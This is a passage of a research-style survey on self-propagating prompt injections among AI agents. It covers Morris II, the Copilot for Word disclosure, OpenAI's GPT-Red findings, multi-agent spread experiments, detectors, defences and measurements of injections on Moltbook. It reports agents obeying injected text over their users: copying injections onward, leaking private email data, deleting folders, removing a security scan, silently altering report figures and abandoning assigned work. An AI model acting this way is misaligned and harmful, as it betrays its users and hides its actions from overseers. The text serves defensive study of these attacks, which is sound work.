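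The hijacked accounts of October 2026 most closely resemble agents that obey an injection. Their owners had done nothing malicious and some had real followers, so banning all of them would have punished the wrong people. A password reset would not help with an agent, because nobody has stolen its login. An administrator could end the agent's login session, as some did for dormant accounts in October. That would stop the agent from posting without deleting its account or cutting off the rest of the server. But the operator might log the agent in again without knowing what had happened.

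Limiting a server, the mildest blocking measure, would protect agents only partly, because an agent that already follows an infected account would still receive its posts, including any copies of the injection. Suspending the server would stop those posts but also cut off its human users, and an administrator would have to decide whether to do that because of a few agents there.

A warning about a self-spreading injection would have to reach the agents' operators as well as server administrators. In the 2024 waves, an administrator who received a warning could stop the spam on their server by deleting the spam accounts and closing registration. With an injection, the administrator could delete the copies and suspend the agents' accounts, but only the operators could clear the text from the agents' saved notes or install a fix. In October 2024, some administrators took more than a day to answer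 warnings, and six never did. No comparable figures exist for agents' operators.

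## Experiments on whether one agent copies an injection onward

The worked examples so far have assumed a value for p, the chance that a susceptible agent passes an injection on. Since 2024, researchers have tested this step directly by giving an agent an injected text and checking whether the agent reproduces it in its own email, document or message. Agents copied the text nearly every time in some tests and never in others, partly because the tests used very different models.

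### Morris II

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) presents Morris II, a self-propagating injection named after the 1988 Morris worm. It targets email assistants that store incoming mail and search it whenever the user wants a draft. The assistant gives the most relevant stored emails to the model as background, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If one of those emails carries the injection, the model may copy the injection into the draft, along with private information from the other emails. The recipient's assistant then stores the new email, and the cycle can start again.

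The researchers called this a "zero-click" worm, meaning the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the assistant must still store, retrieve and process the text automatically.

In the revised version of their study, Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on an assistant they built with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave it real emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, using 100 emails from each of 20 employees and adding the injected email to each mailbox. The assistant then wrote new emails from a subject line, expanded short drafts and replied to incoming mail, with 1,000 trials of each task. The researchers never released the worm on a real email system, and IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* notes that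 they did not try it on a publicly available assistant either.

For each trial, the researchers recorded whether the assistant retrieved the injected email, whether the draft contained an exact copy of the injection, and whether it leaked at least one private item. A copy with a single changed word counted as a failure even though it might have worked on the next assistant, so this measure probably understates the spread. They multiplied the three success rates. When the model received 20 emails as background, the product was about 20% for replies and expanded drafts. It was lower for emails written from a subject line, because the search retrieved the injected email less often.

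Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new assistant once in every five emails. If an infected assistant emailed ten people with similar assistants, about two would receive a working copy, an R of 2. But in this design a person sees each draft before sending it, a check that is missing when an agent posts without approval. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the leaked information would remain visible even if an attacker hid the injection.

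Retrieval depended heavily on factors outside the model. When the assistant could draw on 70% of the mailbox, it retrieved the injected email between 19.5% and 77.1% of the time, depending on the harmless text around the injection. With 60% of the mailbox available, one method of searching for similar emails found the injected email in 57.1% of trials and another found it in 19.9%.

Copying was far more reliable. In a separate test, Cohen and colleagues passed the injection through a chain of 20 assistants, each of which wrote an email that became background for the next. They repeated this with 50 random orderings of the employees and always included the injected email in the background, so retrieval could not fail. The success rate for copying and leaking together stayed above 90% until the eleventh hop. By the twentieth it had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how much other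 mail the model received.

Over the same 20 hops, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at around 100%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%. If these figures are the share of chains still intact, even Gemini 1.5 Pro copied the injection about 98% of the time at each hop.

For these models, the main obstacle was getting the injection into the text they read. Agents that read the newest posts in a feed don't search for relevant text first, so they could encounter an injection more often than the email assistants did. However, all the models in the study date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them.

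The worm was also less accurate at stealing information than at copying itself. When the researchers had it collect email addresses, 26% of the addresses it returned did not appear in the background emails. With 100 background emails instead of 10, the figure rose to 37%. The model had often made up a plausible address from a person's name.

### A detector that looks for copied text

Cohen and colleagues also proposed a detector called Virtual Donkey. It compares each draft with the emails the model received, because a self-copying injection should appear in both. It measures the overlap in three ways and passes the scores to a simple classifier, which warns the user if the draft looks suspicious. This takes much less computing power than asking a second model to read every draft.

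The researchers trained the classifier on 70% of a set of 10,000 drafts, half of them containing the injection, and tested it on the rest. It caught every injected draft and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the others. That rate could still be a nuisance in practice. If one draft in 10,000 carried an injection, users would see about 150 false alarms for every real one.

The detector still worked well when the researchers changed the injection's malicious task or the way it tried to override the model's other instructions. It did less well on a different collection of emails. They did not test it against an attacker who knew about the detector and adapted the injection to avoid it.

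*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested a later public version of the detector with a stricter definition of success. The injection was an instruction to do a harmless calculation with a number from the receiving agent's latest email. Because the number changed every time, an agent couldn't succeed by repeating an earlier answer. Xiao passed each agent's reply to the next and counted the first agent's reply as a working copy only if both the second and third agents did the calculation.

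With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, 19 of 72 attempts produced a working copy, and the detector missed 8 of the 19. It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. Half of the legitimate tasks asked the agent to quote a text or reuse a template, and these accounted for 68 of the 70 false alarms. The detector flagged none of the 48 ordinary acknowledgements, so the overall rate of 36% is a poor estimate of its false-alarm rate on normal mail.

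Xiao raised the detector's threshold to a level that gave no false alarms on one set of legitimate replies. At that threshold, the detector still gave 15 false alarms on a second set, and it now caught only one of the 19 working copies. Xiao also found that the public version calculated some of its published error rates incorrectly. Correcting them lowers the main classifier's false-alarm rate from 2.2% to 1.9%.

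The detector therefore seems to recognise copied text well but self-propagating instructions less well. This would be a serious weakness on a social network, where people and agents constantly quote and repost one another's text.

### Copilot for Word

On 28 July 2026, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy disclosed that hidden instructions could pass from one document to another through Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Unlike the Morris II assistant, Copilot for Word was a commercial product in wide use. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* reports 30 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats.

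In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot used an infected document as a source for a quarterly report. It halved every financial figure in the report and copied the hidden instructions into the new document, where it concealed them. According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, Copilot mentioned neither action to the user. CyberInsider's *Microsoft Copilot for Word vulnerable to self propagating worm like attack* explains that Måløy's earlier research dealt with injections that influenced a single interaction.

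The new document can then infect others if someone uses it in another Copilot task, even if the original is gone. Willison (2026) quotes Måløy's summary on this point and describes the attack as the first hidden text of its kind designed to copy itself.

Smith stresses in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* that someone has to give an infected file to Copilot as source material for the instructions to spread. Receiving or previewing the file isn't enough. TechRadar adds that Copilot can also find the file itself while searching the user's online storage. The user doesn't have to choose the infected document, but does have to ask Copilot to write or edit something. Each hop also depends on people sharing and reusing documents, so the instructions would spread at the pace of office work. An agent that checks a feed every few minutes could pass a text on much sooner.

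Måløy had reported the flaw to Microsoft in March. Microsoft made two fixes during the 144 days before disclosure, but the attack still worked at the end of that period, according to The Next Web. McCann (2026), in *Hidden Prompt Can Make Microsoft Copilot Spread Through Word Docs*, calls the fixes partial. Willison was not surprised that neither fix covered the whole class of attack.

Microsoft updated Outlook within about a month of ILOVEYOU. If it could not close this flaw in nearly five months in a product it controls, Fediverse administrators, who control neither the agents nor their models, have little chance of closing it.

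Måløy's proof of concept shows that Copilot can copy an injection, but not how often it would. Måløy withheld the exact text, which protects users but makes it harder for other researchers to measure the rate.

### OpenAI's simulated email, files and chat

*Self-replicating prompt injections exist*, which OpenAI published on 25 September 2026, describes injections that the company's own automated attacker found in simulated workplaces. The post is part of a series of OpenAI reports on unwanted model behaviour that began nine days earlier with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

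The attacker was GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its other models (OpenAI, *GPT‑Red*, 2026). In June, OpenAI was using it to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to injections. According to *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), an account of the post in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, the researchers gave GPT-Red the extra goal of making the target model repeat the injection somewhere that others could read it. Cross's *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (2026) dates the discovery to 27 June.

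In the email example, an agent that was supposed to answer a message replied in the wrong language and included the injected text. In one of the file examples, an agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the injection into a file. In another, an agent removed a security scan from a software build script. The attacker and the target in the email and file tests were both based on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model.

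The example closest to a social network used a simulated Slack, a workplace chat service. Messages drew the agent away from its user's task over several steps, until it messaged other people and reposted the injection. The attacker and the target were both versions of GPT-5.5, a larger model than GPT-5.4-mini. OpenAI had released the newer GPT-6 Astra by the time it published the results.

None of this affected anything outside the simulated tools. Cross also points out that in the examples one agent reproduces an injection, but no second agent reads the copy and acts on it. A few successful examples also don't show how often the attacker failed. The examples do show that the agents could carry out another harmful instruction and copy the injection in the same task, which an attacker would need if the aim were to do damage as well as spread the injection.

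The injections in the post came from a model that researchers had instructed to produce them in a simulation. *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026) reports that there was no known case outside such tests. 华尔街见闻's headline, *OpenAI自曝：AI模型或已在全网秘密植入自我复制提示词*, made the finding sound much more alarming, suggesting that OpenAI's models may have secretly planted self-replicating prompts across the internet.

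OpenAI said it published the finding because the attack was new, not because it had caused an incident. Morris II had demonstrated the basic idea two years earlier, and Måløy's disclosure came two months before OpenAI's. The more important development is that an automated system found working injections, since an attacker with a similar system would not have to write and test each one by hand. OpenAI now uses self-replication as one of the attacker's goals when it trains new models, and expects those models to be more resistant.

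### From copying to spread

| Test | Model or product | Setting | Did a second agent act on the copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II | Models from 2024, since replaced | Email assistant built for the study | Yes, in simulated chains of up to 20 hops |
| Copilot for Word | Microsoft's product in July 2026 | Real product | Possible in another Copilot task, but a person has to start it |
| OpenAI's September 2026 finding | GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 | Simulated email, files and Slack | Not shown |
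| Xiao's test | GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol | Simulated email | Yes with Luna, no with Sol |

Xiao's test comes closest to measuring p for recent models. Luna produced working copies in 26% of attempts. If a quarter of the agents that read an injection pass on a working copy, R reaches 1 with four readers per copy. GPT-6.1 Sol produced no working copies in 72 attempts, and none of its 216 replies contained the calculation. The models may differ less than they appear to here, because Xiao let Sol reason a little before answering but did not let Luna reason at all.

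Sol's result is encouraging, but 72 attempts are too few to rule out an outbreak on a busy network. If 60 agents read each copy, R reaches 1 when one in 60 passes it on. A model that passed on one injection in 60 would still pass on none in 72 independent attempts about 30% of the time. Sol might also copy an injection that nobody has tried on it yet. Xiao prepared the injections in advance and did not revise them when they failed, whereas OpenAI trained its attacker to find text that worked.

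On the other hand, Xiao gave every injection directly to the agent and used a harmless task. Models may be less likely to follow instructions that would hurt their users. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of spread among several agents, also predicts lower success rates outside the laboratory, because other messages compete for the model's attention and platforms may shorten or filter the text.

Xiao's data also help show whether an agent that ignores an injection once will keep ignoring it, which matters for feeds full of reposts. Xiao ran the same 72 texts through Luna twice, with different numbers for the calculation each time. Thirteen texts produced working copies the first time, and seven of those did so again. Of the 59 that failed the first time, 12 produced working copies the second time.

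Some texts were clearly more effective than others, but a text that failed once could still succeed with Luna on another reading. Repeated copies in a feed would therefore give an injection more chances with the same agent, though the repeats would probably help less than if every reading carried the same independent risk.

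## Experiments on spread through groups of agents

Morris II and Xiao's test passed injections along a line of assistants, each writing to the next. In a group, one infected agent can reach several others, but their tasks, defences or conversations may hinder the spread. Researchers have run group experiments with as few as six agents and as many as a million simulated ones. Nearly every agent became infected in some experiments, but in the one that most resembled a social network, no injected text spread beyond the first agent without help from conventional malware.

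### Early simulations

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o. One agent started infected, and the agents talked in random pairs each turn. The injection took an average of 4.7 turns to reach all 10 agents in the smallest town and about 11 turns to reach all 50 in the largest. Infecting five times as many agents took little more than twice as long because every newly infected agent also spread the text. In a second condition, where agents judged for themselves which memories were important, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

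*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) simulated up to a million agents that all ran LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images as well as text. The infection was an image that agents stored and showed to one another. It spread from one agent to almost all of the million in 27 to 31 rounds of random paired chats.

In each round, half the agents asked questions and the other half answered, and only the questioner could infect its partner. If β is the chance that it does so and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers during a round, the infected share c changes at the rate

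dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

An infected agent asks questions in half of the rounds and stays infected for an average of 1/γ rounds, so R is β/(2γ), and the infection dies out if β is no more than 2γ. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, R is 4 and the infection levels off at 75% of agents. Larger populations take only slightly longer to infect. If every chat spreads the infection and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

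Both simulations used a single model and random meetings, which favour spread. The image in Agent Smith also had an advantage over text, since agents passed it on without rewording it.

### How often agents pass an injection on

*ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, March 2026), later renamed *AgentWorm*, tested unmodified OpenClaw software on a closed network. In each trial, an infected agent tried to infect a clean one. A trial counted as a success only if the clean agent kept the injected text, carried out its harmful command after a restart, and then passed the text on during a routine conversation. Across 1,800 trials with four models, 64.5% succeeded. The later version added a fifth model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, bringing the total to 2,250 trials, of which 63% succeeded.

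| Model | Kept the text | Carried out the command | Passed the text on | All three | All three, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% | 22% |

The overall success rate understates spread, because an agent can pass on the injected text without carrying out the harmful command. Kimi often blocked the command but still infected other agents. The operator of such an agent might not notice anything wrong.

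On the other hand, the infected agent could make up to three attempts, each with as many as eight turns of conversation. A post in a feed usually offers no such chance to persuade a hesitant reader. The first-attempt figures are therefore a better guide to spread on a social network, though even a first attempt could include several turns of persuasion.

Success also depended on how the text arrived. Across all five models, 82% of trials succeeded when the infected agent recommended a malicious add-on, 55% when it sent the text directly in a chat, and 51% when it shared a web page. The success rate for direct text, the route most similar to a post on a federated network, ranged from 96% with Minimax to 31% with Kimi.

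Success seems to depend on what the harmful command does, at least for some models, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. In their tests, when GLM-5 received the text directly, 62% of trials succeeded if the command collected information about the machine, but only 16% if it took further orders from the attacker.

In *Mind Viruses*, an August 2026 preprint, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues found a clearer difference between harmless and harmful texts. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that makes agents pass it on once they adopt it. They used an automated search to generate the texts, then introduced them into two kinds of groups of agents.

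One experiment used a team of six agents with a shared programming project. The infected agent could only send messages to the others. A text that promoted whale conservation spread in every model tested, and some agents abandoned their assignment to plan software for translating whale calls. A text that promoted AI rule over humans spread in DeepSeek V3.2, a Qwen model and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the infected agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to convince the rest, few of the others adopted either kind of text.

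The other group was a chain of paired conversations. An infected agent talked with a clean one for ten turns, then both lost the conversation and kept only their files. If the second agent's files showed that it had adopted the text and would probably pass it on, it then met new agents. This test used four texts that asked for actions ranging from saving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files.

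The first infected agent spread the text in 61% of its conversations, and agents further along the chain did so in about half of theirs. The more common failure among these later agents, in 28% of conversations, was not passing the text on properly, often because they didn't mention it at all. In another 21%, the new agent refused or failed to adopt it. In a separate condition where agents had programming tasks, infected agents often became absorbed in the work and never mentioned the text.

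Newer or more capable models were not always safer. Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the text even when the researchers infected it directly, and warned its partner instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5, although in the programming team it had rejected the text about AI rule. A model's resistance to one text may therefore be a weak predictor of its resistance to another.

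*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) reports even higher rates. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in 100% of tests, at the first hop and over several hops. But the study doesn't give the number of tests, and both models are small and predate 2026.

The more useful result comes from Zha and Wang's tests of the software around the models. They tested three open-source agent programs, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. In each program, and in a chain that crossed from one program to another, an injection infected three agents in a row without anyone adapting it to the next program or taking any action after the first message. Operators on a federated network choose their own software, and this result suggests that the variety may protect them less than they hope.

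### How texts change along the way

In a follow-up experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran 90 chains of up to five hops, using Minimax, the most easily infected of their models, as the default. When agents sent the text directly, 74% of attempts at each hop succeeded, compared with 96% in single direct-text trials with the same model. These chains averaged 3.0 hops. As agents reworded the text, its instructions became vaguer and sounded less like orders from someone in charge.

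Shared web pages succeeded more often, at 86% per hop, and add-ons reached 96%, because every agent received the same original. That also gives defenders a single target, since all later hops that depend on a page fail if its host takes it down.

At a success rate of 74% per hop, any single chain of infections would eventually end, but an outbreak could still continue. If each infected agent tries to infect two others, it infects about 1.5 on average, so the number of infected agents grows.

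Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a text can keep spreading while losing its original meaning. One text began by promoting American dominance, but after several hops agents were telling one another how much they depended on the type of processor and operating system they ran on. An attacker might have little use for such a result, but defenders who searched for the original message would miss the altered text.

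Texts that asked for a specific action changed less. All four were still spreading after 20 hops. For two of them, most surviving copies were identical to the original, while the other two accumulated changes. When the researchers tested altered versions on new agents, some infected more agents than the original had. Rewording can therefore strengthen an injection as well as weaken it, because the versions that spread best leave the most copies.

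Reaching 20 hops was easier because the researchers ran 20 conversations at each hop and started the next hop only from the successes. With a 50% chance of success at each hop, a single line of agents would get that far about once in a million attempts. The researchers also deleted everything else the agents had saved, which removed distractions that a working agent would have.

### A projection for 40,000 agents

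Zhang and colleagues used their success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, roughly the number they counted as active. In the projection, all agents run the same model and each contacts five others in every cycle of interaction. Operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, but cleaned agents can be reinfected.

An infected agent running Minimax would infect 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others in its first cycle, and one running Kimi would infect 5 × 0.40 = 2. Even with Kimi, the infection would level off at about 95% of agents. If operators cleaned up half of the infected agents in each cycle, the infection would still level off at 37% to 58% of agents, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more frequent cleanup can't prevent an outbreak by itself.

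That conclusion depends on each agent making five contacts per cycle. When operators clean up half of the infected agents per cycle, each infected agent has to infect at least one other per cycle to keep the outbreak going. At Kimi's success rate, this takes 2.5 contacts per cycle. If agents made two, the outbreak would die out.

With a clean-up rate of 5%, an outbreak would persist even if each infected agent infected only one other every 19 cycles, so slow clean-up can sustain an injection that hardly spreads. The projection also counts every contact as a full trial with up to three attempts. If each contact allowed only one attempt, Kimi's first-attempt rate of 22% would produce 1.1 infections per cycle from five contacts, instead of 2. Clean-up would also help more if operators fixed the weakness when they removed the text.

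### When the message is a public post

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a private imitation of Moltbook. Six agents filled it with posts and comments. A clean agent then visited the site, where the newest post contained the injected text. If the agent adopted the text, the researchers wiped its conversation, moved the site's clock forward two hours and let the agent post. They then showed its post to another clean agent.

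Some posts infected Gemini 3 Flash and Haiku 4.5, but infecting even one agent was difficult. After an extensive automated search, the researchers had not found any text that spread to a second agent. Even a harmless post inviting agents to welcome newcomers failed to spread. An infected agent turned the invitation into a long reflection on its own impermanence, which resembled the other posts on the site but did not infect the next reader.

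The researchers had some success only with a text that relied partly on conventional malware, so that the agent did not need to copy the instructions accurately. With this text, posts by infected agents infected the next agent about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 5% on GPT-5.4, but it did not work on Haiku 4.5.

| Study | How agents met | Success per contact | Furthest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
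| Lee and Tiwari | Random paired chats | Not reported | All 50 agents |
| Gu and colleagues | Random paired chats, with an image | Varied in the simulations | Nearly all of a million agents |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chat between OpenClaw agents | 31% to 96% for direct text | Five hops, the most they tested |
| Zha and Wang | Shared chat channels | 100%, number of tests not given | Three agents in a row |
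| Papadopoulos and colleagues, chain | Paired chats | 61% at first, then about half | 20 hops |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, feed | Public posts | Low | One agent, without malware |

The two tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues are the most informative comparison because they used the same two main models and the same kind of automated search. Moving from a private conversation to a public feed made more difference than 20 hops of copying. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of messages from a partner, and other posts diluted the injected text. In a separate test, telling agents that they were on an agent network substantially lowered the infection rate.

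On the simulated site, returning agents recognised the names of the few other agents and may have thought that posting again was pointless. The researchers still expect spread on the real Moltbook to be harder. Their result may carry over less well to Mastodon, where an ordinary repost keeps the exact wording and so avoids the dilution seen in the experiment.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call mind viruses a "real but currently limited risk". Writing one took a lot of trial and error, and a text that worked on one model often failed on another. Harmful texts also have to overcome the model's safety training, so better safety training reduces this risk too. Attackers also often have an easier option. On Moltbook, for example, any post can reach any agent, so flooding the site with automated posts may work better than persuading agents to write them.

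This last argument is weaker for federated networks, where an injection that agents copy could reach servers that the attacker's own accounts cannot. The researchers make a similar point about agents connected through many smaller networks. They add that an established infection would be hard to remove, because any agent operators missed could reinfect the others.

### Warnings and restrictions

The simplest defence Papadopoulos and colleagues tried was a short paragraph in the agent's standing instructions. It warned that some agents carried self-spreading ideas and told the agent not to comply with or pass on any it met. In the chain of paired conversations, this warning stopped the four action texts completely. Some warned agents persuaded their infected partners to delete the text.

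The researchers then used their automated search to look for texts that could overcome the warning. In more than 150 attempts against Haiku 4.5, no text spread beyond one hop. All the texts the search could produce relied on explicit instructions to pass them on, which is what the warning describes. The researchers don't rule out that a text that spread in a less obvious way might get past it.

Zhang and colleagues found written rules much less effective. They tested three increasingly strict sets, based on what OpenClaw users recommend to one another, on the four original models. General advice to be careful lowered the attack's overall success rate from 65% to 55%. Telling agents to treat outside text as information, not instructions, lowered it to 53%. The strictest set, which also told agents to refuse outside requests to change their own settings, lowered it to 37%.

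The two studies used different models and attacks, so it's hard to tell why the results differ so much. One possible reason is that only the mind-virus warning named the act of spreading, which all self-propagating injections share. The difference matters for containment. If R starts at 2, a fully protective warning reduces R to 1 once half the agents have the warning. Zhang and colleagues' strictest rules would leave R at about 1.1 even if every agent had them.

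Restrictions outside the model don't rely on its judgement. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, preventing OpenClaw agents from running unapproved commands stopped the harmful commands, but agents still passed on the injected text 70% of the time, compared with 76% without the restriction. A sandbox, which discards changes that an agent makes to its own files, stopped the whole cycle in every trial. The researchers also found 50 configuration files on GitHub from active or past use, none of which turned on either protection. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but there is little sign that operators turn on the sandbox when it isn't the default.

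Zha and Wang propose a stricter system called RTW-A, which tracks text from untrusted sources. It blocks the model from rereading saved untrusted text while the agent can send messages, run commands or change its memory. An agent that has just read something from outside loses those powers until a check outside the model restores them. Zha and Wang prove that an injection cannot complete its cycle under these rules, provided the software intercepts every relevant reading and labels everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted.

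In tests, RTW-A blocked every chain the researchers had demonstrated. However, they tested it on only one of the three programs and have not yet published how much it slows an agent down. They report that it did not disrupt ordinary work, which may be true for an agent that mainly serves its operator. But on a social network, RTW-A would stop agents from replying to strangers' posts, and relaxing the rule for replies would reopen the route that an injection needs.

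### What laboratory groups leave out

Most of these groups ran on one model at a time. Agents on a real network run on many different models, and a text has to work on enough of them to keep spreading. Suppose five agents read each copy, 30% of agents on the network run a model that passes it on 80% of the time, and the rest always refuse. R is then 5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.2. In a laboratory group where every agent runs the susceptible model, R would be 4.

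The paired experiments also delivered every message to its target, and the simulated feed put the injected text at the top. On a real site, a post competes with others, and many agents never see it. Ranking could push an injection out of view within minutes or show it to thousands of agents. The rate at which one agent infects another in a laboratory can't show which outcome is more likely.

None of the experiments included a moderator who removed copies. If moderators deleted each post after half of its eventual readers had seen it, R would fall by half. Moderators would have to act quickly, since Holtz found that Moltbook posts often received their first comment within seconds. People might also notice strange posts and tell the agents' operators, but none of the simulated groups included this.

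Small changes in these conditions can reverse a forecast. With five readers per copy and Zhang and colleagues' 55% success rate for direct text, R is 2.75. If only half of those readers see the post, and half of those run a resistant model, R falls to about 0.7 and the outbreak dies out. A larger audience would raise R. Researchers can measure audience size only on networks that agents use.

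## Injections observed on social networks used by agents

Moltbook provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Its posts are public, so several research teams began collecting them within days of its launch on 28 January 2026. They found many injections, but the evidence on whether agents obeyed them or passed any on is much weaker.

Press and policy accounts often fail to distinguish between posting an injection, an agent obeying it, and an agent copying it. Fortune (2026) wrote that injections on Moltbook "can propagate on a mass scale". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that a single injection can spread through the whole network, and cites a count of 506 posts containing injections from the site's first 72 hours. That count doesn't show that any agent obeyed or copied an injection.

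### How many injections people posted

The figure of 506 comes from *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026), published by the Norwegian research institute Simula. The report defines a prompt injection as an attack that embeds malicious instructions in content an AI system will process. By this definition, 2.6% of the 19,802 sampled posts contained one. Riegler and Gautam traced 60 of the 506 to a single account, which posted almost the same text each time and asked agents to upvote the post and follow another account.

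That account was part of a much larger campaign, according to *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026). On 31 January, that account and a second one published 1,884 posts with an injection of this kind, more than a thousand of them in one minute. A single operator probably controlled both accounts. If the Simula sample had included the whole campaign, its injection rate would have been about 11% instead of 2.6%. A few hours of one person's activity can therefore change the measured rate severalfold.

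10a Labs used a language model to sort 228,684 posts and classed 18.28% of them as harmful, mostly because they were toxic or manipulative. Only 1.48% were classed as malicious, and that category includes scams, phishing and harmful code as well as injections, so the study gives no separate rate for injections. The classifier may also have put most of the January campaign's posts in a milder category, since the largest group of similar posts in the malicious category had only about 207 members.

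Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched 483,065 posts and comments for patterns typical of attacks and found 15,915 matches. They classed only 3.7% of these as prompt injections, or about 0.12% of all posts and comments. They counted commands for Moltbook's programming interface, which made up 61.5% of the matches, as a separate type, whereas the Simula count included posts with such commands. Together, the two types make up 2.1% of posts and comments, close to Simula's 2.6%, so most of the apparent disagreement comes from how each team defined prompt injection.

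*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a survey from a master's programme at the National College of Ireland, found the highest rate, with 13,799 injections in 137,014 posts and comments (10.07%). Keane searched for keywords and checked the method by hand on 500 items. In a smaller first sample, 65.2% of the hits were phrases that told the reader to adopt another identity, and 16.7% were marketing. Agents on Moltbook often discuss identity and jailbreaks, so some of these phrases may have been part of a discussion or a joke.

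A narrower count of Keane's first sample would include direct commands, claims of special authority, attacks on an agent's standing instructions and explicit requests to ignore all rules. Those four categories contain 519 of 47,735 items, or about 1.1%.

Keane's figures also contain errors. The paper reports a rate of 18.85% for the first sample, but its count of 4,209 injections in 47,735 items gives 8.8%. Keane argues that one very active account inflated the first rate, which then fell as the sample grew. With the correct figure, the rate rose slightly. The figures for that account are also inconsistent. It had 1,137 hits in the first sample, but the 3.1% share that Keane gives for the larger sample would be only about 430 hits. The larger sample expanded the first, so the account's total there should be at least as high.

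| Study | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts | Instructions aimed at agents that read the post | 2.6% |
| *Agents in the Wild* | 483,065 posts and comments | Prompt injections alone | 0.12% |
| *Agents in the Wild* | The same | Prompt injections and commands for the site's interface | 2.1% |
| Keane | 137,014 posts and comments | Keywords, including identity phrases and marketing | 10.07% |
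| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | Malicious posts of every kind | 1.48% |

With the same keywords, Keane found rates of 0.5% on Clawk and 2.51% on 4claw, two other networks for agents. Keane attributes the difference to how the platforms work, but it could also reflect where attackers expect to find the most agents. The samples from those networks were small, at roughly 10,000 and 5,000 items.

These rates matter less for estimating spread than they seem to, because a self-propagating injection needs only one starting post if R is above 1. The counts do show that people wrote injections for agents within days of having them as an audience, and that a feed on Moltbook was likely to contain some.

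### Whether agents obeyed

*Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild*, by Zenity Labs, a security company's research team, describes individual attacks instead of counting them. In one, an account published an emotional story that drew agents to its other posts, some of which contained instructions to transfer cryptocurrency. Several agents recognised the attack and warned others in the comments. Zenity had not verified whether any agent sent money.

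Replies are the easiest evidence to collect. *Agents in the Wild* classified 4.9% of the replies to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, such as warnings to other readers. Another 17% discussed the post as a philosophical idea. Many of the posts urged agents to free themselves from human control but gave no specific instruction, so 4.9% is not a success rate for prompt injections. Replies are also weak evidence of what agents did, since an agent can upvote a post as instructed without commenting, or write that it agrees without doing anything.

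Many injections asked for votes, but the posts' scores can't show how many agents obeyed. Attack posts had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for other posts. However, the top post had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 times the number of agents in the dataset, and one agent had published a way to exploit a flaw in the voting system.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) looked at how agents respond to instructions in general. It found that 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained words that might prompt an action, such as "use", "should" or "how to". This is close to 10a Labs' 18.28% for harmful posts and Keane's mistaken 18.85%, but only by coincidence. A harmless software tutorial would count only toward Manik and Wang's figure.

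Posts with instructions drew more replies that urged caution than other posts did, and slightly fewer that expressed support. Manik and Wang see this as an early form of social regulation among agents. It may be, but they had no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction. A warning also helps only the agents that read it before acting on the post.

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes the most direct test on the live site. The researchers published posts that led agents to a harmless page run by the lab, and logged the visits. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries.

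The agents on Moltbook only opened a link, though The Decoder's headline said that researchers had "hijacked" the site. This shows that a stranger's post can prompt many agents to act, which is a necessary step for any injection, but opening links is a normal part of reading a site and need not conflict with what the operator wants. When Zenity Labs tested posts privately on agents with GPT-5.2 and Claude models, the agents mostly ignored simple injections. This fits the finding of Papadopoulos and colleagues that agents are more suspicious of posts than of private messages.

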